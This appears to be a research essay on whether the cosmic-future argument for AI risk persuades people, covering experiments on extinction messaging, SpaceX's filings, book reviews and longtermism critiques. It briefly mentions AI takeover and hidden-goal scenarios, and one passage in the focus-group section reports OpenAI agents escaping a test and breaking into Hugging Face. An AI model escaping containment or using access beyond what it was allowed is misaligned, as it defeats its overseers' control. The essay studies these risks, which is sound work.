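He pointed out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and little over their own governments. That's true, but people usually say it as a complaint about how the world works, and it doesn't justify leaving them out of an even larger decision.

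Rees's Mars scenario is closer to a voluntary transition. The settlers change themselves, and everyone who stays on Earth can remain human. The transition stays voluntary only if the settlers' descendants, or the machines they build, leave Earth alone. Someone who cares about consent would want protections for people on Earth to be in place before anyone created beings powerful enough to ignore their wishes.

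Consent could also affect whether the outcome is a loss at all. If people gradually choose to have fewer children and hand their projects to machines they trust, humanity might end without anyone being wronged. An AI that killed eight billion people would wrong all of them, even if its descendants lived wonderful lives.

### Will any successor do?

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but disagreed with him about how to respond. He said that future humans will also be more capable than we are, but we'd be very worried about giving them power if we knew they were going to be Nazis. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring, but that choice wouldn't settle the matter, because it has no direct effect on what the systems do.

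Sutton answered that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was doing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

They came closest to agreeing when they discussed children. Patel said parents shouldn't plan their children's careers in detail, but should give them good values in case they end up with power. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but thought people could still aim for AI that is honest and refuses to do harm. Sutton agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable, and warned against feeling entitled to decide how the whole future should go.

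One of Sutton's own points supports the case for caution. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and later merges what they learned into its own mind. The returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton says you could "lose your mind this way". An AI spread over many star systems would face this problem every time it received a message from a distant copy. Tegmark's argument for AI as the turning point requires good initial values to last, and because of this problem they might not.

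People who want to slow the transition and people who want to steer it disagree about how long steering would take. Patel wants developers to influence AI's values as they build it. Bostrom in 2003 and Tegmark in his recent warnings put safety ahead of speed. Both groups believe that some successors would be far worse than others, and that people can affect which kind they get. Sutton accepts the first claim but is much more doubtful that people can affect the outcome.

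### SpaceX and the "light of consciousness"

Companies have also stated cosmic aims in their documents. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI and announced the deal on its website (Telecompetitor, *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space-based data centers*). SpaceX wrote that the companies were "scaling to make a sentient sun" and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The immediate plan was to put data centres in orbit, where they can run on sunlight.

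SpaceX used the same phrase about consciousness in its mission statement for investors. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes life on one planet as a "single point of failure" that carries existential risk "with a probability of one". That is right over unlimited time, since any danger that never goes away will eventually strike. But the filing puts the wait for natural extinctions at millions of years, and Ord's estimate of a one in ten thousand chance per century implies a similar wait. Natural disasters are therefore a reason to settle other planets eventually, but not much reason to hurry.

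The passage lists asteroids, volcanoes, changes in the Sun and human wars as threats, but not AI, which the company calls "our greatest tool for innovation and navigation" a little later. The company says AI makes the mission more urgent because it can speed up exploration and needs more electricity than Earth can easily supply. So SpaceX uses the argument from existential risk to support building AI faster, whereas Bostrom used it to put safety first. Thorstad's doubt that a Mars colony would protect anyone from a superintelligence is a serious problem for a company that wants to build both.

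In the first three months of 2026, AI took about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital expenditure ($7.7 billion of $10.1 billion). That seems at odds with Fortune's (2026) reading of the company's filing as proof that SpaceX is "a Mars company" and that everything else it does is there to support the trip.

In the filing, SpaceX also looks forward to Kardashev Type II status, when a civilisation uses the full output of its star. The long-term goal for its chip-making project is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. At that rate, matching the Sun's output would take 380 trillion years. Production would have to grow exponentially to reach that level before the Sun dies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, with a first terawatt doubling about 48 times. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* mocked the contrast between such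 ambitions and the company's more cautious language to investors.

SpaceX's two descriptions of AI also imply different futures. If AI is a tool, people have to carry consciousness to the stars themselves. A "sentient sun" would itself be conscious, and would be the kind of digital heir that Page defended and Musk, in Tegmark's account, feared.

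## What experiments show about audiences

Bostrom, Tegmark and SpaceX all point to the size of the future to argue that something matters now. It is unclear whether this persuades people, because no published study seems to have compared a warning about AI with the same warning plus material on the cosmic endowment, the Fermi paradox or machines as humanity's heirs. Researchers have tested messages about human extinction, a related but narrower subject.

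A message about extinction could convince people that extinction would be worse than they had thought, convince them that it is more likely, or make them more willing to do something about it. Any of these changes can happen without the others. A reader could agree that losing the whole future would be the worst thing that could happen and still regard a hostile superintelligence as science fiction, while another could take the danger seriously but prefer to spend the money on hospitals. Bostrom's claim that humanity could lose 10^58 future lives bears on how bad extinction would be, but gives no reason to think it more likely.

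### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the greater difference was between the two wars, because only extinction ends humanity's future. The expected-value argument for preventing extinction depends on the same judgement.

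Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and lowered the share of people killed from 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants who chose the difference between 80 per cent and 100 as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

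The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the US, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each person read one randomly chosen version of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
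|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| The basic question, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Unless humanity dies out, it enjoys a very long and utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

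As Parfit predicted, most members of the public disagreed with him that extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate deaths, most of which also occur in a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity. The zebra and sterility versions support this explanation, since more people found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe caused less immediate human suffering, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance.

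The questions in the last two rows are the closest anyone has come to testing the cosmic framing. They keep the catastrophe the same but describe more of what it would destroy, as Bostrom does when he counts future lives. A reminder that humanity could go on to "a long future" if anyone survived roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The utopian version, which described a world without war, crime or depression, more than tripled that share. The pattern holds when the calculation includes people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. In Britain the shares are then 19 per cent for the basic question, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the utopia.

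Neither version mentioned space or how many people the future might contain. The utopia was both very long and very happy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and happiness. A reader who already pictures a long and happy future on Earth may care little that settling other galaxies could multiply the number of future people many times over.

Participants also had to accept the utopia as part of the question, which a real audience need not do. When the same researchers asked 183 other Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived, the average answer was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant about as good as today. People who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse. Anyone arguing from the cosmic stakes would therefore have to convince most readers that the future will be wonderful before its loss would matter much to them.

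Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad even without being told that the future would be utopian. The study included only 71 of them, so the figure is rough, but it is far higher than the public's. Writers in this group who find the astronomical numbers compelling are probably poor judges of how other people will react to them.

The results were similar in Britain, the US and Oxford. No independent team seems to have repeated the three-way comparison since.

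### Why a bigger loss may not change priorities

The closest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original. It reports five studies run in the US and China between 2022 and 2024. Asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither, between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said bad. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent in the first US sample (185 people) and 15 per cent in the Chinese sample (143 people).

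Those are high estimates of the chance of human extinction, but participants said the chance would have to be much higher before they would make preventing it their top priority. The median threshold was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants.

Answers also depended on whether people considered extinction alone or alongside other issues. Asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. A poll about extinction alone can therefore greatly overstate the public's commitment to preventing it.

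Two experiments tested ways to change these priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before society should make it the top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Coleman and colleagues hoped the comparison would make people notice how much larger the second disaster was. It worked to some extent, lowering the median probability people required for the global risk from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

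Expected-value reasoning would have lowered the threshold much further. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who counted only expected deaths would set the threshold about 8,000 times lower for extinction. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should then act on a one-in-8,000 chance of everyone dying. Although participants lowered their threshold, they were no more willing than the control group to prioritise preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other current problems.

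The other experiment gave half of its 568 American participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected-value reasoning. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that might kill thousands. Of the trainees, 85 per cent got at least two of three practice questions right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to human extinction, but their priorities matched those of the untrained participants. The trainees also gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5 per cent compared with 12 per cent among the untrained, so the lesson made more of them conclude that the risk was too small to come first.

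These participants had learned the expected-value method and still didn't reach the conclusion, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the argument will persuade the public. Bostrom's version multiplies by trillions of future lives, not by the deaths of people alive now, so this wasn't a direct test of it. Participants' answers about priorities may also depend on the surrounding questions. On a scale from −3 to +3, the untrained group in the second experiment scored 1.2 points lower than the control group in the first, a far larger gap than either treatment produced.

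### Whether warnings make the danger seem likelier

Reading about the cosmic stakes could make people think an AI disaster is more likely, or it could make the whole subject sound absurd to them. The available experiments measure how more ordinary warnings about AI affect people's estimates of the risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest of these studies. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the US, for three online experiments. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about harms it causes today, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*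 so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. To measure capability, they had people rate how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. This wording combines two different beliefs, since someone may think AI could kill everyone without expecting that it will. The researchers noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be.

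The experiments mainly tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and showed no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

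Reading five headlines in an online survey is limited exposure, though, and the people who read them don't allocate research grants or write laws. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals, but notes that it leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister has limited time for AI, so a meeting about superintelligence might replace one about biased software even if the minister worries about both.

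AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent.

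One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The survey introduced it like the others, as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a great deal to music. People rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but the ratings suggest that calling an argument compelling doesn't mean much in a survey like this.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, including one that compared it to a second intelligent species, ranked lower. An argument headed "large impacts" was among the weakest, and an appeal to expert opinion was the weakest. A commenter on the post plausibly suggested that some people may have lowered their estimates to match the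 experts, since the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent and the median participant had started at 11. Each argument had only around 45 participants, so the order could change in a repeat of the poll, and AI Impacts itself calls the exercise "small and scrappy".

In an earlier round of the polls, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. People who hear one side of the case may therefore change their estimates slightly, then reverse the change when they hear the other side.

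The largest change in views comes from the least representative audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares were also the two people on stage. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence is an extinction threat. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments.

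About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after it. They each chose a range for the probability that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. A third of the 89 chose a higher range after the event, 7 per cent chose a lower one, and the rest gave the same answer.

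Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, though two people are too few to establish this.

The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a persuasive speaker and then answering the same questions again. The authors acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher numbers, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual before the talk, because people who go to a Wednesday evening talk arguing that everyone will die mostly take the idea seriously already. When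 a 2023 survey put a similar question to AI researchers, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5 per cent.

Support for action was already too high for the event to raise it much. Before the event, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96 per cent did. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. However, agreeing with a sentence on a phone requires no sacrifice, and Coleman and colleagues found that support of this kind can shrink when other causes are listed alongside it.

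### What makes people willing to act

Campaigners care most about whether a message gets people to act, and they or their consultants have done much of the research on this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and they argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

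In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which displayed four messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, which let the researchers place all 18 on one scale. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and messages about children did nearly as well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health, with existential risk last.

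The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it only shows how the messages compare, and would produce a ranking whether all 18 won support or none did. The study had no control group that read no messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also report from focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect the worry to politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore cause a good deal of anxiety but little campaigning.

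The paper's abstract overstates the results by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". The theme ranked worst or second worst for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

The paper offers psychological explanations for the poor results. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. If the last explanation is right, messages about distant galaxies should do even worse. But the message test compared themes, so it can't confirm any of these explanations. The paper also suggests that inflation and the cost of living probably helped the messages about jobs.

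Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the problem with arguments about extinction may be that people find extinction hard to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of sessions, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen to a script. Engagious does this research commercially, and its summary doesn't identify a client or give the number of participants.

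In July, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that they stopped dismissing warnings about future dangers as scaremongering. The August script differed in other ways too, and the firm didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not fully explain the change in reactions.

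The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films, among them *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, and if so, an association with science fiction does not always make people dismiss a warning. In these sessions, though, the association accompanied a real event, and talk of galaxies full of emulated minds would evoke science fiction without one.

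The firm also tested an optimistic script from the other side of the debate, which promised enormous improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of these claims. The utopian version in the 2019 experiment moved opinion strongly, but people there had to take the wonderful future for granted, so it may have less effect on people who are free to doubt it. Bostrom's future of 10^58 good lives is a far larger promise than better healthcare and may be even harder to believe.

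Participants in the July sessions supported the six proposed policies, including government safety tests and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may not need to fear extinction to support such rules. That fear could still affect how much they will pay for the rules or whether they remember them when they vote, but the sessions measured neither.

Research on climate change gives mixed evidence about appeals to the future. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or a similar letter that appeared to come from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity.

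By contrast, Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* reports that in message tests across 23 countries, a story about protecting future generations raised strong support for government action by 11 percentage points, more than any other story tested. The results may differ partly because the comparison groups did. The parents who received no letter still read about climate change, whereas the control group in the 23 countries read nothing, so some of the 11 points could come from seeing any case for action. A story about making polluters pay raised support by 7 points, and the 4-point difference between the two stories is a better guide to what future generations added.

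Both climate studies asked people to think about successors they could imagine, or almost imagine, meeting. Nobody knows whether people would feel the same way about digital minds around another star in a billion years.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give different people the same warning about AI and change only what they read about the stakes. Four groups would be enough for a start:

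| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No warning | An article of the same length about something unrelated |
| Warning only | How people might lose control of AI, with extra background on how AI works to match the length of the other articles |
| Warning and a long future on Earth | The same warning, and the many generations who might live here if it is heeded |
| Warning and the cosmos | The same warning, and the galaxies and lives that humanity could lose |

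The third group is included because Sagan estimated 500 trillion future people on Earth alone. If his version works as well as the cosmic one, mentioning other galaxies adds nothing to the argument's effect. Researchers could also add groups that read about the Great Filter or about machine successors. Presenting the lack of any sign of aliens as a warning might raise readers' estimates of danger, and mentioning machine successors might put off readers who would otherwise have accepted the argument.

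Each article should be written in several versions, because one clumsy sentence about Dyson spheres could lower the average for a whole theme. This happened in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where a single odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental-health theme.

On credibility, participants would then say how believable the article was, how much they trusted its writer, and whether it sounded like science fiction. On concern, they would separately estimate how bad the outcome would be and how likely it was. On policy, they would choose between AI safety rules and other uses of public money, because people agree too easily when they don't have to give anything up. They could also give part of their payment to a relevant charity, and answer some of the questions again a month later.

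Studies should measure credibility separately from policy support. Suppose mentioning the galaxies makes one reader in ten more supportive of safety rules and leads another one in ten to dismiss the warning. Average support would not change, and researchers who looked only at policy would conclude that the framing made no difference. If the warning's credibility fell while the perceived badness of the outcome rose, that would show both effects.

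The effects may be small, so the groups must be large. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The numbers in brackets set the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and the chance of catching a real effect at 80 per cent. To detect a difference of five percentage points, each group needs about 1,570 people, or 6,300 for all four. To detect three points, it needs about 4,360, or 17,400 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800, so the smaller version is well within reach.

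Even that experiment could miss a rare effect. If the cosmic argument leads one reader in 5,000 to spend a career on AI safety, it could matter a great deal, but a group of 1,570 would probably not include such a reader. Asking people who already work in the field what first convinced them would help, but they may misremember, and their answers would not represent readers whom the argument put off.

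## How the framing fared in public

Nobody has run that experiment, so most of the evidence about how people react to the cosmic argument comes from what they have written about it. Reviewers and critics recorded their own reactions, and campaigners argued over whether to keep the far future in their pitch. None of them is a typical reader, and a reviewer who predicts that the public will lose interest is guessing.

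### What reviewers made of *Life 3.0*

The AI researcher Stuart Russell reviewed Tegmark's book for *Nature* in 2017. He did not strongly dispute its premise that today's decisions may determine whether life spreads through the universe, a possibility he found "both seductive and overwhelming". He was a sympathetic reader, having co-written an article with Tegmark about the dangers of superintelligence three years earlier.

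The historian Yuval Noah Harari thought Tegmark was probably right to discuss AI on a cosmic scale, but feared that most readers would not follow him. In his *Guardian* review, which Gulf News also ran as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, he wrote that politicians can barely make decisions on a scale of decades, let alone millennia, and that people were busy with Donald Trump and Brexit. He also expected that much cruder AI, which could predict people's feelings and manipulate their choices, would transform society long before a superintelligence arrived.

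Impett was more hostile, complaining in *New Left Review* that the book had more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work. He mocked its black-hole power plants and laser-driven trips to Alpha Centauri as "fancies". He placed Tegmark in a line of physicist-popularisers from Sagan to Rees, and warned readers not to assume that the AI safety movement had developed among the engineers who build the systems.

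Impett has a point about expertise, because knowing how to get energy from a black hole doesn't help anyone predict what a neural network will do. But his description of who worries about AI is out of date. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development.

Trade reviewers noticed the speculation but didn't necessarily object to it. Kirkus Reviews called the book "expert but often wildly speculative". Publishers Weekly's reviewer found it engrossing, but suggested that civilisations whose main economic resource is beautiful theorems would appeal mostly to technology enthusiasts, and that many other readers would see a future in which people either depend on machines or are extinct.

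Some reviewers introduced the book with more familiar concerns than the far future. Although Keating is a cosmologist and was writing for physicists, he began *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (2018) with Einstein's remark about the weapons of the Third and Fourth World Wars. Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia* (2017) began with news stories about AI in courtrooms and policing.

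The book became a best-seller despite its cosmic chapters. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the *Wall Street Journal*, Rose (2017) gave Tegmark part of the credit for the growing belief that superintelligent machines could become dangerous. But Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, so his influence may come more from organising than from his writing about galaxies.

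### Aliens in the headlines

Journalists had already used the far future to introduce Bostrom. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described *Superintelligence* as a curious book that had become a best-seller. The caption under his portrait identified him as a philosopher who works on the risks of AI, then quoted his view that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict". The claim would surprise most readers, which makes it a good caption, but it doesn't explain why AI might be dangerous.

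In May 2024, Garrett introduced his paper to the public in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The article's headline suggested that AI might be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilisations, and several science sites republished the piece.

The headline drew attention to the least certain part of Garrett's case. His explanation for the absence of alien signals depends on an optimistic guess about how often life and technology arise, whereas his worries about autonomous weapons and weak regulation would be just as serious if Earth had the only life in the galaxy. Readers who reject the claim about aliens might dismiss those worries too. On the other hand, people who would never open an article about AI regulation may have read this one because it was about aliens. No study has measured which effect was larger.

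### Torres and Gebru on the ideology

The best-known critic of the ethical argument is Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism. Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) claimed that the ethical argument makes present suffering look trivial, because if 10^58 future lives are at stake, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people barely matters unless it also ends or permanently stunts civilisation. Bostrom had written in 2002 that even the world wars were "mere ripples" when seen from the perspective of humanity as a whole. Torres feared that people who think this way would neglect climate change and global poverty, or even excuse serious harm to people today if it seemed to protect the long-term future.

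Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, widened the criticism in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements look in different ways to technology or careful reasoning to improve humanity's future. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to produce better humans. They argue that the same hopes now drive companies to build AI that can do almost anything. In their view, engineers should build systems for specific tasks instead, because nobody can properly test a machine that has no defined purpose.

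On this account, people who warn about superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly belong to the same tradition and want much the same future. Some evidence supports this. SpaceX and Bostrom both appeal to existential risk and the settlement of space, and Moravec's hopes for machine heirs resemble those of today's accelerationists. But the label also hides disagreements that matter for policy. For example, Bostrom in 2003 and SpaceX take opposite sides on whether safety should come before speed. The history of an idea is also weak evidence about whether it is true. Even if every early longtermist had terrible politics, the question of whether AI could escape human control would remain open.

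Defenders mostly reply that Torres attacks a more extreme view than the one they hold. *My Lazy Longtermism FAQ*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that the movement's leading thinkers are all utilitarians and points out that Bostrom openly rejects the label. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers to promote longtermism, which makes future generations a key moral priority, rather than "strong longtermism", which makes them the most important one.

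The weaker claim, that the far future is one priority among several, is much easier to defend. To make it, MacAskill has to limit how far the expected-value argument can override other moral concerns. With that limit, longtermists can answer much of the charge that they would sacrifice people alive today, but they can no longer settle the question by pointing only to an enormous number of future lives.

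### Becker on the physics and the politics

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises both the science and the motives in *More Everything Forever* (2025). His main targets are billionaires such as Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who describe settling space as humanity's destiny. Becker argues that Mars is a hopeless refuge, with toxic soil, intense radiation and almost no air. He points out that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

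He also objects to the idea that space would let the economy grow for ever. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If that grew by 3 per cent a year, a rough calculation suggests that people would need the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years, and all the power Ord expects from the reachable universe in about 2,600. Light would cross only a fortieth of the Milky Way in that time.

This is a good argument against endless growth, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's total, which assumes a fixed number of stars, each with a fixed power output. The arguments about Mars are stronger against SpaceX's claim that a settlement there would protect humanity than against Bostrom's total, because his emulated minds don't need air or soil. Becker's doubts about whether anyone could build conscious computers and self-copying factories do apply to Bostrom, and the case for 10^58 lives includes no engineering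 evidence to answer them.

Becker argues that these futures serve the people who promote them. A billionaire who says he is saving trillions of future people can present his wealth and power as necessary, and treat taxes or labour laws as obstacles to human survival. Becker thinks fear of a rogue AI belongs to the same set of fantasies and distracts from problems such as climate change.

People can have selfish reasons for making a true claim, so Becker's argument about motives can't settle whether AI is dangerous. The complaint about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction from AI's present harms, but their experiments didn't cover climate change or the priorities of wealthy donors, the people Becker is most concerned about.

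### Should campaigners drop the far future?

Some people who worked on AI risk had already concluded that they didn't need the cosmic argument. Many of them belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In February 2022 Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* that the movement's introductory talks and courses should leave out longtermism and astronomical waste. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism and did not really consider himself a longtermist.

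He thought it was enough to claim that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Both claims already sound strange to most people. Each extra claim gives listeners another reason to stop listening, so he saw no point in also asking them to accept a disputed theory about people who don't exist yet.

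Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He cited a forecast of an even chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive by 2052, which meant that anyone under about 50 might be killed by it, along with everyone they know. He found it odd to begin instead by asking people how much they value their descendants in the year 30,000.

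Alexander invented an example to show when the two approaches would disagree. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1 per cent chance of killing all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people should be indifferent, because both options are worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war. He thought such choices almost never come up in practice, since nobody can offer to end that much poverty with certainty. The newsletter Future Matters summed up his worry as one about longtermism's brand, not necessarily its philosophy. Matthew Yglesias made much the same point to readers interested in politics in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

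Several commenters on Nanda's post disagreed. One replied that the importance of a problem isn't enough, because people also need a good reason to think they can reduce the danger, and some AI safety work might increase it. Another said that the moral theory does affect what people should do, because extinction might be a very important problem if only present people count, but may be more important than factory farming or poverty only if future people count too.

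MacAskill raised practical objections in a long comment on Alexander's post. He cited message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most successful messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children", and none of the three mentioned AI or space. He also thought many people disliked the idea of AI risk more than they disliked longtermism, because they associated AI risk with technology executives or doomsday cults.

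He also worried that people who joined for the sake of their own survival might lose interest if AI progress slowed down. If they thought AI was likely to go well, they might want it sooner, since it could offer them "a digital immortality of bliss". Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by calculation in a 2026 paper, in which he counted only people alive now.

This is a serious problem for Nanda and Alexander's proposal. Leaving out future generations makes the argument easier to accept, but it can also change the advice that follows from it. The argument supports trying to make AI safer with or without future generations, but including them can change how many years of delay that safety is worth, a question that became much more pressing in 2026.

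### Amodei's objection to science fiction

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explained why he had said so little about AI's benefits. One reason was that people who imagine radical futures often adopt a "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space exploration. He thought this made readers take the claims less seriously.

He complained that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, so the result can read like a fantasy for a small subculture, though he did not claim that these technologies are impossible. He also disliked AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading people to salvation.

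Amodei follows his own advice in the essay, which covers health, mental health, poverty, peace and work, all on Earth. He mentions that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, the principle behind Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives. But he uses it as an example of the physical limits that would stop even a brilliant AI from changing the world overnight.

In January 2026, Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* and blamed this kind of language for a political backlash. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent when concern about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought the backlash was inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, even though the danger was closer.

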